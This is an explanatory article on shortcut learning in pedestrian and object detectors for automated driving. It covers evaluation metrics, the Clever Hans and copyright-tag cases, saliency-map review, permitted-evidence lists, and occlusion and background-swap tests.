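# Shortcut learning in driving vision systems and how to check why a correct detection was made

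## Why a correct detection can rest on the wrong reason

Cars with driver assistance or automated driving use object detectors to find pedestrians, cyclists and other vehicles in camera images. A detector is a model, now almost always a neural network, that takes an image and returns boxes, each with an object class and a confidence score. Developers mostly judge detectors by how well these boxes match the labelled objects in test images. A detector can score well on this measure while relying on something other than the object, such as the kind of street where pedestrians usually stand. Such a detector can miss a person when a parked van hides their legs, or when the street looks unlike those in the training data. This problem is called shortcut learning. It affects all kinds of image recognition, and some of the clearest evidence comes from outside driving.

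### How a detector works and how developers score it

A detector first converts the pixels into a grid of features, which are lists of numbers summarising the image around each point. Each list draws on an area wider than the point, and often wider than the object there, so a pavement or a crossing can affect the score of a person standing on it. From the features, the network produces candidate boxes, usually several for each object, and gives each one a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The detector then discards candidates below a chosen confidence threshold, and most designs also remove near-duplicates. A detection with high confidence can still be wrong. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024), which deals with pedestrian detection in bad weather, reports false detections with confidences as high as 0.8.

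To score the remaining boxes, developers compare them with boxes drawn by human annotators. They measure agreement by intersection over union (IoU), the area where the two boxes overlap divided by the total area they cover. Suppose the annotator's box around a pedestrian is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and the detector returns a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right. The overlap is 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels, the total area is 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000, and the IoU is 0.6. A box usually counts as a correct detection, or true positive, if its IoU is at least 0.5 and its class is right, so this box qualifies. If it were 15 pixels off, the IoU would be 2,500 / 5,500, or about 0.45. The box would then count as a false positive, and the pedestrian as missed unless another box matched.

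Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of labelled objects that it finds. Lowering the confidence threshold usually raises recall and lowers precision, so benchmarks summarise the trade-off in one number, average precision (AP). Suppose there are four labelled pedestrians and the detector returns five boxes. In order of confidence, the first, second and fourth boxes are correct, and the detector misses one pedestrian. Precision is 1 at the first correct box, 1 at the second and 3/4 at the third. The missed pedestrian counts as 0. In its simplest form, AP is the mean of these four values, about 0.69. Benchmarks differ in how they smooth the precision-recall curve, and they often average AP over all classes.

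IoU and AP don't measure what in the image led a detector to produce a box. Each label gives only a class and a rectangle, so two detectors that return the same boxes with the same scores get the same AP, even if one responds to pedestrians' bodies and the other to crossings.

### Shortcuts, and why an ordinary test set misses them

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions, such as real use. People also commonly use the word for a cue that predicts the label in the training and test data but fails in conditions where the detector must still work.

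Their toy example has a small neural network tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules solve this task: go by shape, count white pixels (the moons are smaller), or go by position. The network learned to go by position, so it did very well on new images with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing once the shapes appeared elsewhere. The people who set the task wanted it to use shape, but nothing in the training data favoured that rule, as *Shortcuts*, a plain-language account in The Gradient by three of the same researchers, points out.

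Anyone checking a detector needs to distinguish between the two kinds of test image in this example. Developers normally collect one body of data and split it at random into a training set and a test set. Statisticians call such a test set independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d., because the same process generated both parts. An out-of-distribution test set comes from different conditions, such as other towns, weather, cameras or arrangements of objects. The difference between these conditions and those of the training set is called a distribution shift.

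An i.i.d. test catches a model that has merely memorised its training images, but not one that relies on a shortcut present in both the training and test data. Suppose, as an invented example, that 95 of every 100 labelled pedestrians in a city's recordings stand on a striped crossing, and that a detector finds a pedestrian only if there are stripes underneath. It finds about 95% of pedestrians in both the training and test data, because a random split puts about the same proportion of pedestrians on crossings in each. A detector that used bodies and missed one in 20 for other reasons would have the same recall. Adding test images from the same recordings would measure recall more precisely but wouldn't distinguish the two detectors. On a road with no crossings, the detector that relies on stripes would find no pedestrians, while the other would still work.

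Geirhos and colleagues cite a similar case in medicine, a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the disease is more common among patients at some hospitals than at others. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026) describes the background as the best-documented shortcut in ordinary photographs and notes that classifiers retain some accuracy on images with the object removed.

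A test set from a different source exposes only the shortcuts that fail under its particular shift. For example, randomising the size of the stars and moons would defeat the rule that counts white pixels but not the position rule. Collecting more data does not solve the problem either, because large datasets also contain systematic regularities.

### Clever Hans and the horse classifier

In the early 1900s a German horse called Clever Hans appeared to read and do arithmetic, tapping out his answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst reported in *Clever Hans* that the horse tapped the number on a card correctly in 98% of trials when the questioner knew the number and 8% when the questioner did not. Hiding the questioner from view cut correct answers from 89% to 6%. The horse was responding to a slight upward jerk of the head that questioners made involuntarily when the taps reached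 the right number.

The best-known counterpart in computer vision also concerns horses. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public benchmark of 9,963 photographs covering 20 object classes. (A classifier names the classes present in an image without drawing boxes, so its AP comes from ranking images.) One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that condenses statistics about small image patches into a long list of numbers and applies a linear rule to it. The other was a deep neural network pretrained on the much larger ImageNet collection. Over all classes the network was clearly better, with a mean AP of 72.12% against 59.99%. On horses the two were almost level, at 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier.

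The researchers then computed saliency maps, which score each region of an image by its importance to one output. The neural network's high scores lay on the horse, but almost all of the Fisher vector classifier's lay in the bottom-left corner, where the photograph carried a small copyright tag naming its source. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) later reported that the tag appeared on about a fifth of the horse photographs, in both the training and test sets, and that those photographs came from a single horse-themed picture collection online. Apparently nobody had noticed the tags, although the benchmark had been in wide use for almost a decade.

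Lapuschkin and colleagues also cut the tag out of a horse photograph. The Fisher vector classifier then no longer recognised a horse, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, the Fisher vector classifier's output changed to "horse".

The tag cannot account for the whole score, since four in five of the horse photographs lack it. Many of the others came from riding competitions, where the classifier used hurdles and other equipment as a second shortcut for the same class. The published edits cover too few images to give a rate, but the maps averaged over many horse images show the same concentration in the bottom-left corner, which makes a fluke unlikely. The classifier similarly recognised boats by the water below them, and it labelled a shipwreck on dry land "aeroplane".

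Recent work on detectors suggests that shortcuts are not limited to older methods, even though the neural network in this comparison ignored the tag. *ContextShift* (Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar, 2026) tested five detectors of different designs on everyday photographs with a single labelled object, keeping the object's appearance but replacing the background with photographs of other places. The number of missed objects rose by between 90% and 227%, depending on the detector. The increase was largest for Faster R-CNN, a long-established design, yet its AP across the range of backgrounds stayed at 0.89 of the original. A 42% fall in its false positives may have helped keep the score high.

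Pasted images can look unnatural, which can impair detection for reasons unrelated to context, so Zlotnikov and colleagues also sorted unedited photographs by how often the object and the scene occur together. AP was 23% to 35% lower for objects in the least typical scenes than for those in the middle group. It was also lower in the most typical scenes, though by less, so detection does not simply improve as the background becomes more familiar. It is fairly clear that detection depends on the surroundings, but less clear exactly how.

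### Four combinations of answer and reason

Whether a detector's answer is correct is a separate question from whether it has the right reason for that answer. A detector can find a pedestrian from her head, torso and legs, or only because she is standing on a crossing. It can also respond to her body and still miss her, perhaps because the training data included few people in that posture. Or it can respond to an empty crossing and report a pedestrian who isn't there.

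Gao, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Aligning Eyes between Humans and Deep Neural Network through Interactive Attention Alignment*, counted all four cases for a classifier that labelled the people in photographs as men or women. Three annotators looked at saliency maps for 750 test images. They called a map reasonable if the highlighted area contained enough to decide the question and nothing unrelated to it, and the majority view decided each case. For the baseline model the counts were:

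| | Reasonable | Unreasonable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 306 | 310 | 616 |
| Wrong answer | 33 | 101 | 134 |
| Total | 339 | 411 | 750 |

The model was right 82% of the time, but in half of those cases the annotators found the basis for its answer unreasonable. A reviewer who checked only the 134 errors would miss 310 of the 411 unreasonable cases.

These proportions will not carry over to a pedestrian detector. The criterion was strict, since a map that covered a man's face and also his bicycle counted as unreasonable even if the face alone would have produced the same answer. The count also seems to vary with the setup. A single annotator, asked the same two questions about 750 other images and an earlier version of the model, marked only 232 as unreasonable. The annotators were also judging maps, which may not show what the model used.

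A detector that relies on a shortcut gives the right answer wherever the cue and the object occur together. In an i.i.d. test set, they occur together about as often as they did in training, so most of the detections the shortcut affects are correct. For example, a classifier trained on PASCAL VOC relied on a photographer's tag to recognize horses. The dataset contained no cars with that tag, so testing never showed the classifier mistaking a tagged car for a horse.

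Sorting errors more carefully does not reveal correct detections made for the wrong reason. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) divides false positives into boxes of the wrong scale, boxes near a pedestrian but badly placed, and "ghost detections" unrelated to any pedestrian. This helps show which mistakes would most disturb a vehicle, but it leaves all true positives in one category. True positives also usually outnumber errors (616 images to 134 in the study by Gao and colleagues), so inspecting each one by hand soon becomes impractical. Later methods group similar saliency maps so that a reviewer can look at a few examples of each kind.

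### What an explanation of one output is

Reviewing a correct detection requires some account of why the model produced it. Lapuschkin and colleagues wrote that an ideal explanation would set out the whole causal chain from input to output. They knew of no method that did so, and most work only scores each pixel or region by its importance to one particular output.

Such an explanation covers one image at a time, because a neural network can use different features for different examples of the same class. The wheelhouse may matter most in one photograph of a ship, and the sails or the bow in another. Averaging the explanations over many ships mainly shows that ships tend to be in the middle of the picture. An explanation of a detector must also specify which output it explains, because the class score of a box and the position of its edges are separate outputs. The evidence that a box contains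 a pedestrian may differ from the evidence for where the pedestrian's feet are.

Someone still has to judge whether the reason shown by an explanation of this kind is a good one. A map with high scores on a crossing is evidence of a shortcut only if that person has decided that a crossing is not an acceptable basis for reporting a pedestrian. The map may also misrepresent the model. An explanation's faithfulness is the degree to which it shows what the model actually used. One way to test faithfulness is an intervention, a deliberate change to the input or to the model's internal state to see whether the output changes. Cutting the tag out of the horse photograph and hiding the questioner from Hans were both interventions.

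## Deciding what evidence a detector may use

Developers can define what counts as a good reason for a detection by listing the permitted evidence, which is the image content a detection may rest on. For a pedestrian detector, the list would include parts of the body. Developers would also have to decide less obvious cases, such as whether a kerb may count. They should finish the list before anyone looks at an explanation of a detection.

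### Why the list comes first

A reviewer who starts with the saliency map can find a plausible explanation for almost any pattern. The reviewer can say that the detector was locating a pedestrian's feet if the high scores lie on the pavement below her, or picking out her silhouette if they lie on the wall behind her. Either explanation may be true, but looking at one map tests nothing if the reviewer would have accepted both.

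People do seem to read ambiguous pictures this way. In *Contextualization or Rationalization?*, Wang, Borland and colleagues (2026) showed scatterplots to 60 people online and 10 in person. Each plot contained a trend and a set of clusters that were about equally visible. When the variable names suggested a causal link, such as study time and grades, people tended to report the trend. When a pattern conflicted with their beliefs, they often explained it away by supposing that data were missing or that an unseen third factor was involved. A saliency map of a street scene probably leaves at least as much room for interpretation as these scatterplots did.

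Saliency maps can also look sensible when a network has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects cases in which standard methods produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. A survey of user studies, *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), cites an experiment in which even random heatmaps raised people's trust in a system. Psychologists responded to a run of false findings in their field partly with pre-registration, which means recording the hypothesis and planned analysis before seeing the data. A list of permitted evidence similarly records what a detector may rely on before anyone sees its saliency maps.

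The most direct evidence comes from Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained image classifiers on data in which a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background indicated one class. They then added the signal to images that a model had assigned to other classes, and counted the model as relying on the signal if more than 85% of the predictions for those images changed.

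In a second part of the study, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for deployment. They saw its predictions with one of three kinds of explanation, or with none. Without a warning about possible spurious signals, participants could not detect the classifier's reliance on them with any of the explanations. With a warning, only concept activation helped, and only when the signals were visible. Concept activation measures how much an output depends on a property that the user names. Knowing what to look for therefore seems necessary but not sufficient.

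### What makes a cue a shortcut

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann et al., 2024) gives a formal definition of shortcuts that depends on somebody deciding which features are relevant. Let I be the features available in the input and Y the features to predict. Features can be raw pixels or properties such as "stands on a crossing". R is the subset of I that whoever sets the task regards as relevant. A function c(f, y), with values from 0 to 1, measures how strongly an input feature f and a target y correlate in the data. The correlation is spurious if f lies outside R. A model takes a shortcut when it bases its decision on a spurious correlation instead of on the relevant features.

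A cue outside R is spurious however strong its correlation, even at c = 1, and nothing in the data determines R. Steinmann and colleagues use the example of sorting photographs into land birds and water birds. If the task is to classify the bird by its appearance, the lake behind it is irrelevant. But the task could also be to sort birds by habitat, and then the lake would be relevant and the plumage would not. Developers choose R when they list the evidence a detector may use.

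This definition is broader than the everyday one because it does not require the cue to fail anywhere. If the list leaves out pavements, a detector that uses them is taking a shortcut, even in a town where using them never causes an error. A list that is too strict will therefore count some harmless behaviour as a shortcut.

Steinmann and colleagues also separate correlations that exist in the world from those that sampling creates. Pedestrians spend more time on pavements than on motorways, but a correlation between horses and copyright tags comes only from how the images were sampled. More representative data can remove the second kind of correlation but will reproduce the first.

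### How shortcuts enter

Some shortcuts start with things that often occur together, such as pedestrians and crossings. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) notes that a detector that learns such a pairing may report objects that aren't there in scenes where they usually appear, and miss real ones in unusual scenes.

Because the camera is fixed to the car, objects also tend to appear in predictable parts of the image. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts*, point out that in Cityscapes, a widely used collection of street scenes, vehicles are mostly near the centre of the image and pedestrians near the edges. A detector could learn to expect each in its usual place.

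Labelling habits are harder to spot. Suppose annotators have to decide whether a dark shape behind a parked car is a person, and they say yes more readily when the shape is beside a crossing. The detector learns this habit along with the appearance of people. If the same annotators label the test set, a detector that has learned their habit will score higher on it.

A model could still learn the right cue, because the pedestrian's body is usually in the picture too. But training rewards the right output regardless of which cue produced it, and tends to settle on the cue that is easiest to learn. According to Steinmann and colleagues, models are also more likely to learn a shortcut when the relevant features are noisier than the spurious ones. At a distance, a pedestrian's legs may be a few blurred pixels while the pavement is still a broad, even strip. A large network can then memorise the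 few training examples that the shortcut gets wrong, without learning much about what legs look like.

Li and colleagues tested this with buses and trucks, which are often white in driving data. They cropped the images to the relevant area and removed those with many other objects. They then built four datasets in which the share of white trucks was 0.75, 0.8, 0.85 or 0.9, and set the colours of the buses to strengthen the association (the paper is unclear about the exact proportions for buses). As the share rose from 0.75 to 0.9, accuracy for trucks on test data with the same bias went up by 4.2%, so a developer with only that test data would have seen steady improvement. On the original, unbiased test data, AP for trucks fell by 21%.

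Li and colleagues conclude that detectors may depend too heavily on colour or background, but they varied only the colour. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) uses a synthetic benchmark that links four types of passenger vehicle, such as sedans and pickup trucks, to urban, highway, rural and off-road settings. Most of the standard training methods in the comparison failed almost completely on this benchmark.

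### Small objects and objects away from the centre

Reliance on the background also varies from one object to the next. Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, cut objects out of photographs from ImageNet and filled the holes with generated background. They then pasted each object back at different sizes, in the centre or the top right corner, on its own background or on one from another photograph. One of the stronger classifiers, ConvNeXt-Base, was right on 85.9% of the unedited images. Its accuracy on some of the edited ones was:

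| Object's share of the image | Position | Own background | Other background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Centre | 79.8% | 67.4% |
| 1/4 | Corner | 76.5% | 60.9% |
| 1/16 | Centre | 59.6% | 20.2% |
| 1/16 | Corner | 50.1% | 15.0% |

Changing the background lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points for large objects in the centre and by 39 for small ones. The object's position affected this drop less than its size did. Accuracy was lower in the corner throughout, but changing the background reduced it by similar amounts there, 16 points for large objects and 35 for small ones. Data augmentation, which trains a network on altered copies of its images, did not solve the problem. It raised another classifier's accuracy on unedited images from 76% to 80%, but lowered its accuracy on small objects in the corner of an unfamiliar background from 7.0% to 4.5%.

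These figures are for classifiers and will not carry over to detectors, but the trend is still a concern for driving. A pedestrian 40 pixels wide and 100 tall fills about 0.2% of a 1,920 by 1,080 pixel frame, and detecting pedestrians while they are still distant gives a car the most time to brake.

### Whether the surroundings count as evidence

Researchers disagree about whether a detector should use an object's surroundings. Li and colleagues take the strict view that it should rely on the object's own features, such as its contours, and they treat background and colour as distractions. Pedestrian safety is a good argument for this view. A person on a motorway is in as much danger as one on a crossing, and a detector that has learned to find people only in the usual places will do worst where drivers are least prepared for them.

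The opposing argument is that the body sometimes doesn't supply enough information. In *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025) argue against calling every frequent pairing of object and background "spurious". They cite an experiment in which a classifier trained only on backgrounds correctly classified nearly 75% of the images that a classifier trained only on objects got wrong. In one of their own examples, a model misclassified a tightly cropped car as a plug but recognised it in the full photograph. But in another, the surroundings made the model misclassify an apple as a tennis ball. Zlotnikov and colleagues likewise write that context can both help detection and bias it.

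Janouskova and colleagues propose a compromise. Their system first finds candidate objects without naming them and scores how much each one looks like a complete object. A classifier then labels the crop of each candidate and, separately, the whole image. The system multiplies the classifier's confidence in each crop's label by that crop's object score and keeps the highest product. It also multiplies the confidence in the whole-image label by the highest object score in the image, then chooses the label with the larger of these two products.

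An ordinary classifier's accuracy on the standard ImageNet test was 82.4% with the whole image, 82.2% with the crop alone and 83.4% with the two combined. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that are unusually hard for classifiers, its accuracy was 10.4%, 30.0% and 25.6%. Using only the crop hurt SigLIP2, a model trained on images with captions, more on the standard test. Its accuracy fell from 82.1% to 77.2%, and the combination raised it to 82.4%. Some of these gains may simply come from combining two predictions.

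The compromise is less accurate than using the crop alone when the background is systematically misleading. On a synthetic set of dog pictures in which each breed's usual background changes between training and testing, a classifier retrained on crops scored 94.3% from the crop, while the combination scored 83.0%. All of these tests involve classification, and none involves driving. For a pedestrian detector, keeping the two sources of evidence separate looks more useful than the rule for choosing between them, because that rule lets a confident prediction from the scene override evidence from the pedestrian's body.

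### A worked list for pedestrians

A list can put this into practice by marking each cue as permitted, supporting or forbidden. A permitted cue may produce a detection by itself. A supporting cue may raise the confidence when part of a body is visible, but it must not produce a detection alone, and its absence must not stop the detector from finding a person in plain view. A forbidden cue should not affect the output. The marks below are one defensible choice for a detector that has to work on all public roads.

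| Cue | Mark | Expected failure if the detector relied on it |
|---|---|---|
| Head and torso | Permitted | Misses people whose upper body is behind an umbrella or an open van door |
| Legs | Permitted | Misses people standing behind a parked car |
| Bicycle | Supporting only | Reports a person beside an unattended bicycle; takes someone pushing one for a cyclist |
| Kerb | Supporting only | Misses people in the middle of the road or on roads without kerbs |
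| Crossing | Forbidden | Misses people who cross elsewhere; reports people on empty crossings |
| Building windows | Forbidden | Misses people in parks, on bridges and on open roads |

Even the permitted cues come with a failure, so the developers should also require that the detector can manage without any one of them.

The kerb and the crossing get different marks because they provide different kinds of evidence. A kerb shows where the ground is, which helps with judging a figure's size and movement. *Occlusion-Aware Diffusion Model for Pedestrian Intention Prediction* (2025) describes a case in which a model without information about the kerb mistook a standing pedestrian for one starting to walk, because the car's own motion made her seem to drift. That model predicted whether people would cross, which is a different task from detection. A crossing mainly indicates that people are often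 there. Some developers might still reasonably allow it as support for detecting a half-hidden figure, but they would then need to show that the detector does not get worse at finding people elsewhere.

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 shows that assumptions about bicycles and crossings can be dangerous. An Uber test car hit a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crossing. The final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and never as a pedestrian. Each time the class changed, the system discarded its record of her movement. The report also found that the system could identify pedestrians away from a crosswalk but did not assign them the goal of crossing the road. An earlier NTSB document, quoted by Euronews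 (2019), had said that the car could recognise pedestrians only near a crosswalk. Engineers had designed the rule about crossing goals, and the classifications came from radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light), so this was not a shortcut that a camera-based detector had learned. But a detector that had learned to expect pedestrians only at crossings could fail in the same place.

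No list will include every cue. If a reviewer finds that the detector responds to an unlisted one, such as the reflective strips on delivery bags, the developers should mark the new cue, date the entry and test it on images that were not used to find it. Otherwise they are again choosing an explanation to fit an attribution map they have already seen.

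## Testing the detector on hidden bodies and changed surroundings

A list of the failures expected for each cue gives developers predictions to test. Testers can hide or change a cue and measure how accurate the detector remains, without access to the network's internals. The result depends a good deal on which pedestrians are included in the score and on what else changed along with the cue.

### Which pedestrians the score counts

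Pedestrian benchmarks mostly use the log-average miss rate (LAMR) instead of AP. The miss rate (MR) is the share of labelled pedestrians that the detector fails to find, or one minus recall. Because it depends on the confidence threshold, the evaluation fixes nine levels of false positives per image, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 1. At each level, the evaluator finds the lowest threshold c that keeps false positives within the limit and records the miss rate there. The score is the geometric mean of the nine values:

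LAMR = exp[(1/9) × Σ ln MR(cᵢ)]

A lower score is better. A geometric mean gives small values more influence than an ordinary mean. For example, miss rates of 20%, 10% and 5% have a geometric mean of 10% and an ordinary mean of 11.7%.

Researchers usually report this score for the "reasonable" subset of CityPersons, a set of pedestrian labels for the Cityscapes street scenes. The subset contains pedestrians whose box is at least 50 pixels tall and whose visibility is at least 0.65. Visibility is the area of the box around the visible part of the body divided by the area of the box around the whole body. Annotators have to estimate where any hidden part of the body is. The evaluation ignores all other pedestrians, so missing them doesn't affect a detector's score.

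This rule can exclude the person who matters most. Suppose a shopping trolley hides the lower 40% of a woman five metres in front of the car. Her visibility is 0.6, so the rule leaves her out of the score but counts a man in full view on a pavement about 80 metres away. Feifel, Franke and colleagues give a real case in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2022). In one CityPersons image of a group crossing the street, the subset leaves out a person standing directly in front of the car.

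They propose sorting pedestrians with segmentation labels, which assign each pixel to an object and so show what is hiding whom. Their categories divide the CityPersons validation set as follows:

| Category | Meaning | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Foreground | Clearly visible, at least 190 pixels tall | 348 |
| Background | Clearly visible, less than 190 pixels tall | 1,269 |
| Environmental occlusion | Largely hidden by things such as cars, signs or plants | 364 |
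| Crowd occlusion | Largely hidden by other pedestrians | 438 |
| Ambiguous occlusion | Hidden by both | 130 |

The 190-pixel limit is based on a braking distance. At 30 km/h, with a processing time of 0.4 seconds and a friction coefficient of 0.3, the car travels 3.3 metres before it brakes and 11.8 metres while braking. Feifel and colleagues round both figures up, then add a 2-metre margin and another 4 metres for the distance from the rear axle to the front of the car. The total is 22 metres, where a person 1.7 metres tall appears about 190 pixels tall in Cityscapes images. The same formula gives 45 metres at 50 km/h, and a person at that distance would appear about half as tall. Anyone who uses these categories for a faster car therefore has to lower the limit.

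Feifel and colleagues trained 44 detectors, 11 for each of four network designs, and found that the ranking of the designs changed with which pedestrians were scored. On the reasonable subset, FPN-ResNet-50 had the worst average, at 11.6%, and MDLA-UP-34 had the second best, at 10.5%. The researchers then scored only foreground pedestrians and counted only "ghost" detections, those unrelated to any pedestrian, as false positives. FPN-ResNet-50 moved up to second place with 1.9%, and MDLA-UP-34 fell to last with 2.8%. One of the other two designs came first on both measures.

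Even at a confidence threshold of 0.01, seven of the 44 detectors each missed one of the 348 foreground pedestrians. Finding as many of these pedestrians as possible also meant accepting ghost detections. The best detector in this respect still produced 0.48 per image, or about one in every two images.

Only clearly visible pedestrians count as foreground, so the occlusion categories don't separate near pedestrians from distant ones. A child stepping out from behind a van eight metres away falls into the same category, environmental occlusion, as someone behind a hedge at the far end of the street. A tester can fix this by also dividing the three occlusion categories by distance.

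### Hiding part of the body

The definition of "heavily occluded" also varies between benchmarks, even for the same images. *Generalizable Pedestrian Detection* (Hasan, Liao and colleagues, 2020) applies the term to CityPersons pedestrians who are 20% to 65% visible, and reports a miss rate of 39.4% for a detector called CSP. Feifel and colleagues report 49.3% for CSP, but they include people who are less than 20% visible, which probably explains much of the difference. Both figures are several times CSP's 11.0% miss rate on the reasonable subset.

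Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability*, replaced these broad groups with a continuous scale. They collected 724 images containing 820 pedestrians, whose bodies were between 0% and 99% hidden by natural or pasted-in obstacles. To measure how much of each body was hidden, they located parts such as shoulders and knees, checked which were visible, and added up the visible surface with a rule that doctors use to estimate the extent of burns. They then ran seven widely used detectors on the images.

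For most detectors, recall (the share of pedestrians found) began to fall markedly once more than half of the body was hidden. For RetinaNet, it began to fall at about 30%. Two fast designs, SSD and SSDLite, still found most people at up to 60% occlusion, but they produced roughly 100 times as many false positives as Faster R-CNN. In one image, SSD returned 84 boxes, of which one was correct, with a confidence of about 20%. Faster R-CNN returned four, and its correct box had a confidence of 88%. Recall for hidden pedestrians is therefore hard to interpret without the number of false positives.

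Gilroy and colleagues also separated the 568 pedestrians whose heads were visible from the 252 whose heads were hidden. As occlusion increased, the performance of three detectors declined in much the same way for both groups, which is some evidence that they did not depend on the head alone. But there were only about 25 pedestrians with hidden heads for each tenth of the occlusion scale, so a moderate dependence on the head could easily go undetected.

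If a detector relies on pedestrians' bodies, its recall should fall as more of each body is hidden. Unusually high recall at extreme occlusion may therefore be a sign of a shortcut. For example, a detector that still reports a pedestrian when only a shoe is visible may be responding to the crossing beneath the shoe. Moving the same mostly hidden figure to a plain stretch of road would help test this.

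Occlusion also tends to come with other difficulties, such as distance and crowding. Bayzidi, Smajic and colleagues (2022), in *Performance Limiting Factors of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, compared 21 possible causes of failure using six networks, a synthetic dataset of more than 200,000 samples and the much smaller CityPersons dataset. For each factor, they plotted recall at each strength and how often that strength occurred in the data on the same graph. They called a factor performance-limiting only if recall changed with the factor's strength and not simply with the amount of data. A detector that does badly in fog because it has seen little fog may just need more foggy images.

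Nine factors met this standard, and occlusion had the strongest effect. The others were distance, height in pixels, crowding, fog, wet roads, and three measures of edges: in the whole image, along the pedestrian's outline and in the background. The last two are useful in looking for shortcuts because they show that surroundings can impair detection without suggesting a false label. A dark wall hides the outline of a dark coat, and a busy shopfront may make the outline harder to detect. But Bayzidi and colleagues picked some of the nine by looking at the graphs, including the measure of edges along the outline, which had a low correlation coefficient. They also left open whether some rejected factors would matter in a better-balanced dataset.

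All of this evidence is correlational, except where Gilroy and colleagues pasted in obstacles. Henriksson, Berger and Ursing (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Edge Cases from Occluded Pedestrians for ML Systems*, intervened more systematically. They trained three copies of a small YOLO detector on KITTI, a collection of German street scenes. One learned from ordinary pedestrian labels, one from labels around the upper half of the body and one from labels around the lower half. The researchers then pasted a cardboard box over the upper body of each test pedestrian, as if the person were carrying it:

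| Network's training labels | AP, original images | AP, box over upper body |
|---|---|---|
| Whole body | 0.874 | 0.791 |
| Upper half | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Lower half | 0.845 | 0.787 |

The whole-body network performed fairly well, although it missed the pedestrian completely in 8.3% of frames. The lower-half network's AP fell by 0.058 even though the pasted box left the legs untouched, so it must have been using the area above its labels or reacting to the box itself. The whole-body network's AP fell only slightly more, by 0.083, so the missing head and shoulders may not account for all of that loss.

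The detectors in these studies are older designs, and newer ones may do better on the same images, so the methods are more likely than the scores to apply to current detectors. For a list that permits both "head and torso" and "legs", the direct test is to hide each in turn. The same masking can later be used to check whether a saliency map shows the importance of each part correctly.

### Keeping the object and changing the background

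ContextShift, a benchmark by Zlotnikov and colleagues, does the opposite of an occlusion test: it keeps the object and swaps the background. The main experiment started with 1,079 photographs from COCO, a large collection of everyday images. None of the photographs is driving footage, and their objects come from 30 classes, including people, vehicles, sofas and zebras.

The first step was to score how well each object fits each kind of place. Zlotnikov and colleagues ran a separate detector over about 1.8 million photographs of 365 types of scene and counted which objects appeared where. From these counts they computed normalised pointwise mutual information (NPMI):

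NPMI(o, p) = log[P(o, p) / (P(o) × P(p))] / −log P(o, p)

Here P(o) is the share of all images that contain object o, P(p) is the share that show place p, and P(o, p) is the share with both. The score runs from −1, for pairs that never occur together, to 1, for pairs that always do. It is 0 if they occur together as often as expected by chance. Suppose 20% of images contain a car and 1% show a petrol station. By chance, 0.2% of images would have both. The score is about 0.29 if the real share is 0.8%, and about −0.18 if it is 0.05%. In the actual data, pizza scored 0.87 with pizzerias, about 0 with indoor pubs and −0.18 with Zen gardens.

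Next, the researchers cut each object out along its outline and pasted it onto 30 backgrounds that ranged from poor to excellent matches. They used only backgrounds in which a detector had found no objects, so that any detection would concern the pasted one. To make the edges less conspicuous, they trimmed a pixel from the outline, softened it, adjusted the object's brightness by up to 15% and blurred it slightly. Finally, they ran five detectors at a fixed confidence threshold of 0.25 and compared the results with those for the original photographs:

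| Detector | AP as a share of the original | Missed objects | False positives | All predicted boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | 0.81 | +90% | −61% | −44% |
| D-FINE | 0.87 | +152% | −33% | −31% |
| Faster R-CNN | 0.89 | +227% | −42% | −35% |
| RF-DETR | 0.78 | +184% | −53% | −43% |
| YOLO26 | 0.93 | +159% | −48% | −36% |

All five returned fewer boxes of every kind. They mostly stopped reporting the object and seldom reported something else in its place.

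AP can make such a change look mild, partly because fewer false positives raise precision. A large increase in misses can also produce only a small drop in recall. If a detector misses 4 objects in 100, an increase of 227% brings the number to 13, but recall drops only from 0.96 to 0.87, about a tenth. Someone choosing between detectors might accept that loss, even though a pedestrian's risk of being missed has more than tripled. A test report should therefore give the number of misses before and after the change as well as AP.

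Zlotnikov and colleagues found that lowering the confidence threshold recovered some of the missing objects, but for many others the detector produced no box with an IoU of at least 0.5, whatever the confidence. On the fifth of backgrounds that matched worst, the share of objects with such a box fell by 22.5%, while the confidence of the remaining boxes fell by only 3.3%.

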